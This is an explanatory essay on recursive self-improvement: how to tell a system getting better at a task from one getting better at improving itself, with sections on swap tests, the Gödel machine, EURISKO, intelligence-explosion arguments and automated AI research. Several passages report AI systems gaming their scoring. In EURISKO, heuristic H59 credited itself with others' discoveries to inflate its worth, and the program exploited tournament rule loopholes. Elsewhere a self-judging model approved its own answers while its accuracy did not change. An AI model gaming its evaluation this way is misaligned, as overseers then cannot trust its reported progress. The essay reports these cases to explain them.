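# Getting better at a task and getting better at improving: two kinds of progress in machine learning

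## Two kinds of improvement and how to tell them apart

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets better at a task through experience, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The developers of a chess-playing system, for example, can make it stronger by having it play another million games and adjust itself as it goes. They can also give it a better way of learning, so that it gains more from each game. Both approaches produce a stronger player, and you can't tell from its rating which one they used. The difference matters in arguments about whether AI progress could speed up further progress, because more practice with the same method and a change of method may have very different effects.

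Most such programs today are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means adjusting its weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, for instance how far its forecast of a game's winner was from the actual result. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes those changes. A reward is a score for an outcome, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make behaviour that led to reward more likely.

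Write θ (theta) for the state the chess program carries into its next game: its weights, plus anything else it has stored, such as a book of openings. Write φ (phi) for the procedure that turns experience into a new θ, which covers the choice of practice games, the scoring of results and the rule for nudging the weights. φ is the improver. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots and other systems that learn by acting in the world, put the relation into two equations, given here with θ for their x:

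θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, θₜ, Dₜ)

D is the experience gathered in round t. In the first equation, the current improver produces a new state. In the second, a revision procedure R produces a new improver for later rounds. Performance improvement uses only the first equation, with φ the same in every round, and can continue for a very long time. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without any recursion. Improving the improver means changing φ for the better, which the second equation does not guarantee.

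### Where the system ends

If R never changes, a critic can say that the real improver is untouched and the system is doing ordinary learning with a more complicated state. Developers can respond by making R editable too, but then something else must edit R and decide which edits to keep. However many levels they make editable, some part of the system stays fixed, such as a selection rule, the software that runs the code, or the chip.

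*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, makes the point precise. One can store a changing improvement procedure as code and have a single fixed program, an interpreter, execute it. The changing improver is then just data that the interpreter reads. (Using an interpreter takes some extra work, which can change the result of a close comparison between two procedures.) So every system that rewrites its own improver can also be described as a fixed learner with an unusually rich θ.

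RL², one of the boundary cases that Han and colleagues discuss, is a real method with this ambiguity. Its designers train a network across many tasks until the weights encode a fast way of learning. On a new task the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts through changes in its short-term internal memory. We can correctly call the weights θ when describing the outer training run, or call the weights φ and the memory θ when describing a single task.

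Whether a system improves its own improver depends on what counts as part of the system. Sunehag therefore has the evaluator choose and state the system's boundary before making any comparison, and not change it afterward. If the system is only the chess program, its learning rule is fixed, and the developers who rewrite the rule are outside help. If the system is the whole company, including the developers and computers, the learning rule changes every few months.

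Component names aren't enough to tell the two kinds of improvement apart, either. Strong chess engines use endgame tables, which list the result of every position with few pieces left. Sunehag distinguishes between using such a table during play, building one, and producing a better program for building them; only the last makes the engine easier to improve. Han and colleagues make the same point about robots. A robot's learned model of the world belongs to θ when the robot plans with it and to φ when the robot uses it to generate practice data.

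### The same start and the same budget

With the boundary in place, the question becomes one for experiment. From the same start and with the same budget, does the revised improver yield more than the old one? For the chess program, the developers would take two copies of one version, train one with the old method and one with the new, allow both the same computing time, and test them against opponents that played no part in training. Han and colleagues write the gain from an improver as

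G(φ) = J(θ after the budget is spent) − J(θ at the start),

where J is a score on independent test tasks. The quantity of interest is G(new φ) − G(old φ), averaged over repeated runs. The difference can come out positive when both copies get worse and the new method merely does less damage, so they also ask that the new improver's own gain be above zero.

The "same budget" can be set in two ways. Both copies can receive the same million games, so that the test compares how well the two methods use experience. Or each copy can pick its own games within the same limits, and the test then compares how well the methods both choose games and learn from them. A method that helps only by finding instructive opponents would show no benefit in the first version, so Han and colleagues recommend running both.

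Watching whether a system's progress speeds up does not show whether its improver is getting better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a short proof. In an ordinary run the system and its improver change together, so the later improver only ever acts on the later system, and the record of the run cannot separate their effects. In the paper's example, any improver gains 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. If a run has its early improver at A and its late one at B, its gains grow eightfold, though the improver contributed none of that growth. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because gains shrink near the top of the scale even if the improver is getting better. More data from the same run would not separate the two effects. That requires applying an improver to a state at which the run never used it. The paper calls this comparison a swap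 test, and others call it a paired probe or an ignition test.

The improver must also have no access to the tests. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a loop tries 99 changes that make no real difference and keeps each one whose noisy score beats the best so far. On average, the loop accepts about four changes and measures a gain of two and a half standard deviations of the noise.

Few researchers run the full comparison. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, posted up to mid-October 2026, whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 26 of them the authors claim a better improver, and 23 of those include some relevant comparison. Only four compare an earlier improver with a later one from identical starting points at a matched budget. In one of the four, the developers of a system called MetaRSI made two copies of a released version. The original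 improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the revised improver added 7.2 to the other. Seven more studies compare a run with a changing improver to a run with a frozen one. This comparison is useful for assessing the run as a whole, but because the two runs pass through different states, it does not establish that the later improver is better than the earlier one at any state they share.

### Four levels of evidence

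Han and colleagues turn these distinctions into a scale from L0 to L3. At L0, the program adapts within one game, for example by thinking longer about a position it had misjudged, but loses the benefit when the game ends. At L1, it keeps what it gained and plays later games better. L2 requires that the system itself has revised part of its improver and that later rounds of learning use the revision. L3 also requires the revised improver to produce larger gains than the old one on independent tasks when both have the same starting point and budget.

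The scale grades the evidence for a claim, not how sophisticated the machine is. A robot that rewrites its own training code reaches L2 as soon as its next round of training uses the new code, even if that code is useless or harmful. A learning rule devised by human engineers can easily pass the swap test and still fall short of L3, because the system did not produce it. The chess developers' better method, for example, improved the improver, but the program did not find that method itself.

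Few studies of machines that act in the physical world reach the upper end of the scale. Luo and colleagues found studies in which experience improved a robot's behaviour, and some in which it improved the learning procedure. Recursion, as they define it, also requires the improved improver to help produce its own next improvement. None of the physical studies they reviewed had isolated a gain due to recursion.

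### What changes and who judges

The scale does not cover who or what judges whether a change is an improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies methods both by what changes and by who supplies the feedback: people, the environment, other AI models, or a source that itself changes over time. The source matters because an improver can only optimize for the feedback it receives. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy against a hidden answer key did not change.

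The table applies both questions to common methods. The rows on training language models draw on Liu and colleagues. The rows on meta-learning (training across many tasks so that a model learns new ones faster), reward design and self-rewriting code draw on Han and colleagues.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play: a system trains on games against itself or its earlier versions | Weights | Training rule | The rules of the game |
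| Self-training, as in STaR: a language model trains on those of its own worked answers that came out right | Weights | Filter and training recipe | Known correct answers |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning, as in DeepSeek-R1 | Weights | Rule that turns rewards into updates | A reward, often an automatic check of the answer |
| MAML: meta-learning of a good starting point | Initial weights | Rule for adapting from them | Performance after adapting to a task |
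| Learned optimizer: a trained network computes the weight updates | Update rule | Outer training that tunes the rule | Loss of the networks it trains |
| Architecture search: automatic search for a network's layout | Layout | Search procedure | Test score of each candidate |
| Eureka: a language model writes the reward for a robot's training | Reward code | Procedure that rewrites the code | Results of training in simulation |
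| Research agent: an AI system proposes, codes and tests changes to machine-learning systems | Training code, algorithms and other products | Research process | Benchmarks and tests |
| STOP: a program that improves code works on its own source | The improving program | Language model it calls | Scores on test tasks |
| Hyperagents: a "meta agent" rewrites itself and the agent that does the tasks | Both agents | Task distribution, outer selection and evaluation | Validation tasks, then a separate test |

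The third column is never empty, as expected from the argument about boundaries. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) credits Hyperagents with a separate measure of improving ability (improvement@k, the capacity of a meta agent to generate better task agents), but it also lists the parts of that system that were held constant in the main experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) similarly notes that agents working on machine-learning code make what they produce more efficient without making the research process itself more efficient.

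MAML is an awkward case for the swap test. It speeds up learning by supplying a better starting point, but the test holds the starting point constant, so an evaluator who requires identical starting weights will find no gain. Han and colleagues would record a learned starting point, an adaptive memory and an inherited update rule separately, even though all three speed up learning. That seems right, and it means that a system can learn faster than before without having a better improver.

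### A better improver need not mean acceleration

Suppose the chess program makes 100 errors on a large set of test positions before training, which then proceeds in ten rounds.

Suppose a system starts with 100 errors and a fixed improver removes 20% of the remaining errors each round. It removes 20 in the first round, 16 in the second and about 2.7 in the tenth, leaving about 10.7. The improver removes fewer errors each round even though its ability hasn't changed.

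If the improver's rate instead rises by a tenth each round, from 20% to 22% to 24.2% and so on, it removes 47% of the remaining errors in the tenth round and leaves only 2.0. The number of errors removed still falls every round, from 20 to 17.6 to 15.1 and finally to 1.8. That is fewer than the fixed improver removes in its tenth round, because so few errors are left. An observer with only the two curves would see two systems slowing down. In a swap test starting from 100 errors, however, the tenth-round improver would remove 47 and the original would remove 20.

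In the third case, the rate rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, with each rise half the one before. The rate approaches a limit of about 24.3%, and 7.0 errors are left after ten rounds. This improver, too, is better at the end than at the beginning and would pass a fair swap test. But its rate almost stops rising after the first few rounds, and from then on the system behaves much like one with a slightly better fixed improver.

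| Improver | Rate in round 10 | Errors left after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20% | 20% | 10.7 |
| Rate rises by a tenth each round | 47% | 2.0 |
| Rises halve each time | 24.3% | 7.0 |

One swap test is not enough to distinguish the second row from the third, since both improvers go from 20% to 22% at their first revision. Chen and colleagues therefore treat compounding as a separate claim, which needs repeated swap tests with growing differences. Successive revisions are worth 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 extra errors out of 100 in the second row, but 2.0, 1.1 and 0.6 in the third.

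The examples so far leave out the work of finding a better improver. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts the work of finding and checking a new improver as part of the improvement budget, and this can change which method comes out ahead. Say the developers find a method that removes 30% of errors per round but spend four of their ten rounds looking for it. They finish with 11.8 errors, more than the 10.7 they would have had if they had kept the old method. Over twenty rounds, the same search leaves them with 0.3 errors, compared with 1.2 under the old method.

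### Recursive gain

Sunehag's "recursive gain" extends the comparison to successive generations of a system. A round shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions. First, the system must have helped produce its successor, so that changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor came about. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor, or a larger improvement with the same resources and information. Sunehag defines recursive self-improvement as a chain of such gains across generations, with the evaluator, boundary and way of counting work all held fixed.

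Sunehag measures each improvement from the system that made it, because a successor may find a given level of play easier to reach just by starting closer to it. The result then depends on which improvements count as "comparable". In the toy example with the steadily rising rate, the second version removes a larger share of its remaining errors than the first did (22% against 20%) but a smaller number of them (17.6 against 20). It therefore shows recursive gain if the evaluator compares shares, but not if the evaluator compares numbers of errors. Recursive gain also can't continue indefinitely with improvements of one size. If work comes in whole steps and an improvement of a certain size takes 1,000 of them at first, the number of steps can decrease at most 999 times before reaching one, so a longer chain of gains requires larger improvements.

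Recursive gain and fast progress can each occur without the other. Sunehag notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as comparable improvements take more and more total work, if enough people and machines are added or if machine work replaces the human work that was slowing progress down. For example, a chess company that buys ten times as many computers may improve its program faster than ever, even if its improver has not changed.

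### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Writers disagree about what the phrase covers. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, distinguished three uses in a research note. Some people, among them the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, reserve it for an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

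A single author may need more than one definition of recursive self-improvement. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations from the 1960s to 2026, includes Clark's distinction between a "maximalist" meaning, a system that can design its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

None of the three uses means the same as improving the improver. Self-play under a fixed rule counts as feedback, since a stronger player supplies stronger games to train on. A fully autonomous system could keep building successors by a method that never changes. Faster-than-exponential growth requires more than a better improver. In the case of the halving rises, the improver got better but its rate of progress levelled off.

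In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dropped "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and defined narrower ones. AI research is automatable when AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An intelligence explosion, in their strict mathematical sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. I. J. Good, the British mathematician who introduced the idea in 1965, thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues show that full automation need not bring acceleration if each new idea is harder to find than the last,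 or if some input such as data runs short. The outcome depends on the elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity in the feedback loop when another rises by one percent.

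## The view that only a better improver compounds

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

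The definition does part of the work here. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that human engineers can build. A machine that out-designs those engineers can then build something better than itself, which gives one step of the explosion. For another step, the new machine must also be a better designer of machines than the old one. And for an explosion, the steps must keep coming without getting much smaller or slower. Good's passage asserts the outcome without arguing for either of these premises. (He did name a precondition: to build the first such machine, people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.)

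Cunningham and colleagues' objection about rising difficulty applies here. Machines that can design better machines need not produce an explosion, because the improvements may shrink as design gets harder. An explosion also requires what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that, within some class of systems, a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The thesis is false if design gets harder fast enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has been one of the main developers of the argument since Good. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he quotes Chalmers on the thesis and treats the size of the return as an open problem.

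*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification of self-improvement. Improving performance, including through architecture search, is "weak" self-improvement, which on this view always runs into diminishing returns. Improving the improver is "strong" self-improvement, which could continue without limit.

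### Optimizing the optimizer

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about these questions in late 2008. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. Its developers can make it faster by running it on its own source code, but it still produces the same translations, and running it on itself again changes nothing.

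Yudkowsky allows for one exception, a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimization, so a faster version can try more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total levels off at 25%. Every version builds a better version, as in Good's argument, but there is no explosion because each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before.

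He calls that fraction k, after the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The compiler's k is 0.2. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would likewise either fizzle or explode, and that steady growth at a human pace would require just the right law of diminishing returns. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, quotes him as calling this an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole".

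Timing matters as well as size. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor arrived late, and the reaction could not have sustained itself without them. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The AI counterpart is the difference between a system that has to wait for new chip factories and one that can benefit immediately from rewriting its own software.

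Human researchers have also improved their own tools for centuries, with no explosion so far. Yudkowsky answers that they never changed the most important part of the improver. He arranges the causes of a solved problem in levels. The problem itself, such as building a bridge, is at the bottom. The next level is knowledge, such as the strength of steel, followed by the know-how for acquiring knowledge, such as scientific method. The brain's own algorithms for learning and reasoning are above that, and evolution, which produced the brain, is at the top. A change at any level affects everything below it. People have worked on problems, knowledge and method, but have not changed the brain's algorithms.

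The growth in the historical record came from an improver with a constant core, so Yudkowsky regards it as a poor guide to an AI that can rewrite its core. Similarly, the record of a learning system whose rule people fixed in advance shows what one improver can do, but little about what happens once the improver changes. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse, set out to build tools for building better tools, but it did not take over the world. Yudkowsky wrote that a mouse "isn't recursive enough", though things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive.

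Yudkowsky separately considers whether k would exceed 1 for an AI, and takes up the rising difficulty that Good left out. The pessimistic case is that many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If a thousand units of work return only their logarithm, 3 units, then adding those 3 to the next round raises the return to 3.001, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. He cites human evolution as evidence against this case. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in cognition did not seem to demand exponentially more selection. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. It also measures the returns to natural selection, which is a very different improver from an AI that edits its code, and he concedes that nobody understands cognitive algorithms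 well enough to calculate k as Fermi did.

Besides recursion, the 2008 posts attribute sudden progress to cascades, cycles and insights. In a cascade, one advance opens the way to a different one, as farming led to writing and to specialist trades. A cycle repeats the same step with its own output as input, as in the reactor. An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Yudkowsky attributed what went wrong with EURISKO, which he thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, to a lack of insight.

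### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began EURISKO in 1976 because his earlier program, AM (the Automated Mathematician), had come to produce few concepts worth keeping. AM altered and combined mathematical concepts using several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. Starting from sets, it reached arithmetic and prime numbers. After its first 200 discoveries, the share of new concepts worth keeping fell from 62.5% to under 10%, according to the journalist George Johnson (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984). Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they suited numbers less well. In EURISKO, he stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts so that the program could apply heuristics to heuristics.

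Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), gives a small example of a system revising its own improver. One rule recommended generalizing anything that had often succeeded. The program applied it to a heuristic called H12, making a looser copy by changing an AND in H12's conditions to an OR. The copy was flagged as possibly relevant much more often than H12, but it was actually relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. After a trial it kept two, one of which banned replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

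EURISKO's best-known results come from the Traveller fleet tournament, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on up to 100 warships, with about 50 design choices per ship. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and started the program with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, and about 10,000 battles by Johnson's count, its fleet had 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

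Most opponents at the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle they sank about fifteen of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost about five. After four exchanges they had one ship left, and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO won the tournament, the first in which Lenat had played the game.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final rules only a week or so before the event. Lenat told Johnson that this would not have been enough time in the first year. But most of EURISKO's general heuristics about the game still held, including a rule to prefer nearly extreme designs to fully extreme ones, and it won again, this time mostly with fast, unarmoured ships. This is the closest the story comes to evidence of a better improver, since a related problem took less time. It falls well short of a swap test because Lenat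 reports no run of the original heuristics on the 1982 rules, and some of the time saved may have come simply from knowledge of the game.

Lenat also did much of the work himself. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, though most of them exploited loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

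EURISKO also found loopholes in its own scoring. Every concept had a worth between 0 and 1,000, and one new heuristic, H59, quickly climbed to 999. Lenat found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so he set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He had also made the program's main control loop editable, hoping EURISKO would improve it, but its attempts always produced bugs.

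Accounts of why the program stalled differ. In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic and attributed the earlier failures to how he had written the heuristics. Short pieces of LISP, the programming language he used, correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so small edits to them had often given AM a meaningful new concept. Heuristics were long blocks of code, and small edits mostly broke them. He divided them into many labelled parts, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and the edits began to yield useful heuristics. However, about 500 hours of work on mathematics produced only eleven valuable heuristics, none both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

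Yudkowsky blames a lack of insight, because EURISKO's changes to itself were either blind or followed simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. Lenat came to think that EURISKO lacked knowledge. Lenat (1995) wrote that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, and in 1984 he and Mary Shepherd had begun to write out a million pieces of common-sense knowledge by hand for the Cyc project. On any of these accounts, being able to rewrite its own heuristics was not enough. But EURISKO was only one program, with a very active human partner, and the forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that nobody, as far as its author knew, had ever confirmed the results. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) observed that half a century of attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely had failed, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap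 fallacy".

### The Gödel machine

EURISKO kept changes that seemed to work. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would make only changes it had proved worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine has a program for acting in its environment and, alongside it, a proof searcher. As Schmidhuber explains in *2006* (2007), a retrospective on the field, the software also contains axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the software itself and whatever the designers know of the environment. A utility function u, which the user chooses, puts a number on how well things go, for example the total reward that the machine can expect in future. The proof searcher works systematically through pairs of a candidate program and a proof about it, until it has derived from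 the axioms that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the old program and go on searching).

The machine then switches to the new program, which may overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher, so the improver has no separate level.

Schmidhuber shows in *Goedel Machines* that any rewrite that passes this test is globally optimal in the sense that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. A greedy method can accept a small gain that blocks a larger one later. Such a gain fails this test because the value of continuing to search already includes the prospect of the larger one. The theorem assumes consistent axioms and a formally stated utility function. It does not guarantee that the search will find a useful rewrite, so the machine may keep its original program indefinitely.

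That outcome is likely because useful proofs are so hard to get. To accept a new training method for a chess program, the machine would have to prove that the method will help over its whole future, in a world it only partly knows, and that waiting for something better would help less. Developers usually can't prove even that a new training rule will produce a stronger network, so they train the network and see. Searching for a proof is also hard. Johnson explains that in early AI programs that planned by logic, doubling the number of axioms squared the number of combinations to consider. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, and they report that the Gödel machine's practical descendants have replaced proofs with tests. Tests have the problem that Lenat had with H59, because a change can raise the score without improving anything.

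### The regress of levels

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the argument its current form in *Hyperagents* (2026). In many self-improving systems, a meta agent (a program that modifies other programs) works on the agent that does the tasks. If people wrote the meta agent and it never changes, its design limits how the system can improve. Adding a meta-meta agent to revise the meta agent only moves the limit up a level, and the same happens with every level added. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead combine both agents in one program that can edit itself, which they call a hyperagent. Their solution resembles Schmidhuber's but uses tests instead of proofs.

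The regress shows that a fixed improver sets some limit, but not that the limit is low. The fixed interpreter that runs a hyperagent's code hardly restricts what the improver can become, whereas a hand-written routine for suggesting improvements restricts it a great deal. How much a fixed improver holds a system back therefore depends on which parts are fixed and how much they rule out.

Evaluation stays fixed for hyperagents too, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. H59 shows why a designer would keep the scoring out of the system's reach. But a loop with fixed scoring selects only for what the scoring measures, so people still limit it by hand.

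Their account of an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, qualifies this view. In that system, an agent rewrites its own code, but a fixed routine designed by people determines what it works on. The agent can still get better at improving itself if its tasks are coding tasks, because rewriting an agent is also coding. If the task were poetry, writing better poems would not make it a better programmer. The case for editing the improver directly is therefore strongest when the task requires different skills from improving the system, and much weaker when the skills are the same.

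## The view that a capable general system becomes the improver

If rewriting an agent is a coding task, then training a better coding model also produces a better system for rewriting agents. On this view, improving the improver doesn't require hyperagents or proof searchers. Laboratories can train general models in the ordinary way, on text, code and reasoning problems, until the models can do AI research, and then use them to develop the next model.

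Training such a model changes its weights, which are its θ. If a laboratory uses the model as a researcher, those weights are also part of the laboratory's φ, because the model helps determine how its successor learns. A single training run can therefore both improve the model's performance and give the laboratory a better improver, even if the training rule never changes.

### A workforce made of models

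In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens once AI systems can replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. The feedback after that threshold comes from "business as usual" improvements, such as better architectures, training data and fine-tuning, and doesn't require any model to rewrite itself.

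Much of Eth and Davidson's case rests on how many copies of a model could run at once. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that could train a leading model in 2025 could use the same hardware to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Under the usual rule for sizing language models, a hundredfold increase in training compute means each copy needs only ten times as much compute to run, so the hardware that trained it can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson concede that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

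In Eth and Davidson's simplest model, no copy becomes a better researcher. Each writes one paper a month, and the papers only reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same hardware can run more copies. Whether the later workforce is a better improver depends on what the evaluator holds equal. Given equal hardware, it does more research than the earlier one and would pass a swap test, but given equal researcher-months it would not. Eth and Davidson lean towards thinking that the number of copies can grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

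OpenAI has set target dates for automating AI research. In autumn 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan*, the company's approach includes better algorithms and more computing time for each problem, neither of which requires a model that edits itself. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the full researcher would also set its own research questions.

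Favaro and Clark (2026), in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, describe a similar gap in Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude could already work out for itself how to reach an engineering goal, and could run a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people, but it was much weaker at choosing goals. Favaro and Clark do not think a fully autonomous loop is inevitable, though Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

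*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to a wider set of loops. AI systems can design better systems, which the report compares to genetic evolution. They can also leave behind data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from, as people inherit a culture, or they can divide labour and reinvest what they save. The report includes AlphaZero in the cultural route. AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go by self-play while its design stayed fixed. That is performance improvement, so the report's category includes both kinds of progress. A software tool is harder to classify, because a later model could use it either for its tasks or for research on its successor.

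### Self-editing and automated research

The systems in these plans would read papers, write training code, clean data, run experiments and compare scores, as human researchers do now, whereas those in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts improve by rewriting the algorithms they run on. People call both recursive self-improvement and often apply conclusions about one to the other.

Suppose a model loses track of long arguments. A self-editing system would find the part of itself that caused the problem and repair it. An automated researcher would notice the problem in test results, try several changes to the data or architecture on small models, and train a successor with the best of them. It would not need to understand its own workings any better than a human researcher does. Current models are unlikely to understand them better, since they consist of billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand and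 have no special insight into those weights. If researchers learned to interpret networks well enough, models might use the same methods to edit themselves.

The research route is slower because a new model may take months to train, whereas a self-edit could take effect at once. Eth and Davidson count this training time as one of two major obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues add that even researchers who think at superhuman speed must wait for experiments, and that the experiments get larger. The delay gives people a chance to test each successor before it takes over the work.

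But automated researchers would change their successor's core algorithms, if not their own, when they redesigned how the next model learns. Yudkowsky thought human science had never worked at that level. His argument therefore doesn't fail just because nobody edits a mind directly, though it gives much less reason to expect sudden progress.

### In-context learning

The best precedent for the view is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. RL² deliberately trained a network to learn fast. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and found that it could learn from examples anyway.

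Text often contains small tasks that repeat. A web page might list English words with their French translations, and a network that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the later ones better. Gradient descent (the outer loop) therefore favours weights that can pick up a task from the text so far (the inner loop). After training, a user can put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged.

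Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on puzzles made from distorted words because it was unlikely to have seen such tasks in training. After 100 examples, GPT-3 could remove random symbols from inside a word 66.9% of the time, undo a rotation of the letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably") 38.6% of the time, and solve the harder of two kinds of anagram 15.1% of the time. With one example its scores fell by half or more, and with only an instruction it could rarely solve any. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model did seem to learn these tasks on the spot, though they couldn't rule out that the training text contained similar puzzles. GPT-3 could also use invented words. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other".

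The puzzle results come close to comparing improvers that start from the same level. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Without examples, even the largest rarely solved the puzzles, so presumably all eight started near zero. Given the same 100 examples, the larger models generally improved more. Scaling up ordinary training had made models better at learning from examples in the prompt. However, the models were matched only on the number of examples, because larger models use far more computation on each one.

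Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training, and later evidence points both ways. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Min and colleagues, who shuffled the labels in the examples at random and found that models often still classified text correctly. This suggests that the examples mainly showed the models which familiar task to perform. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, so that following the examples meant going against the usual meanings of the words. Small models fell back on the usual meanings, but large ones followed the new rule if they had enough examples, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

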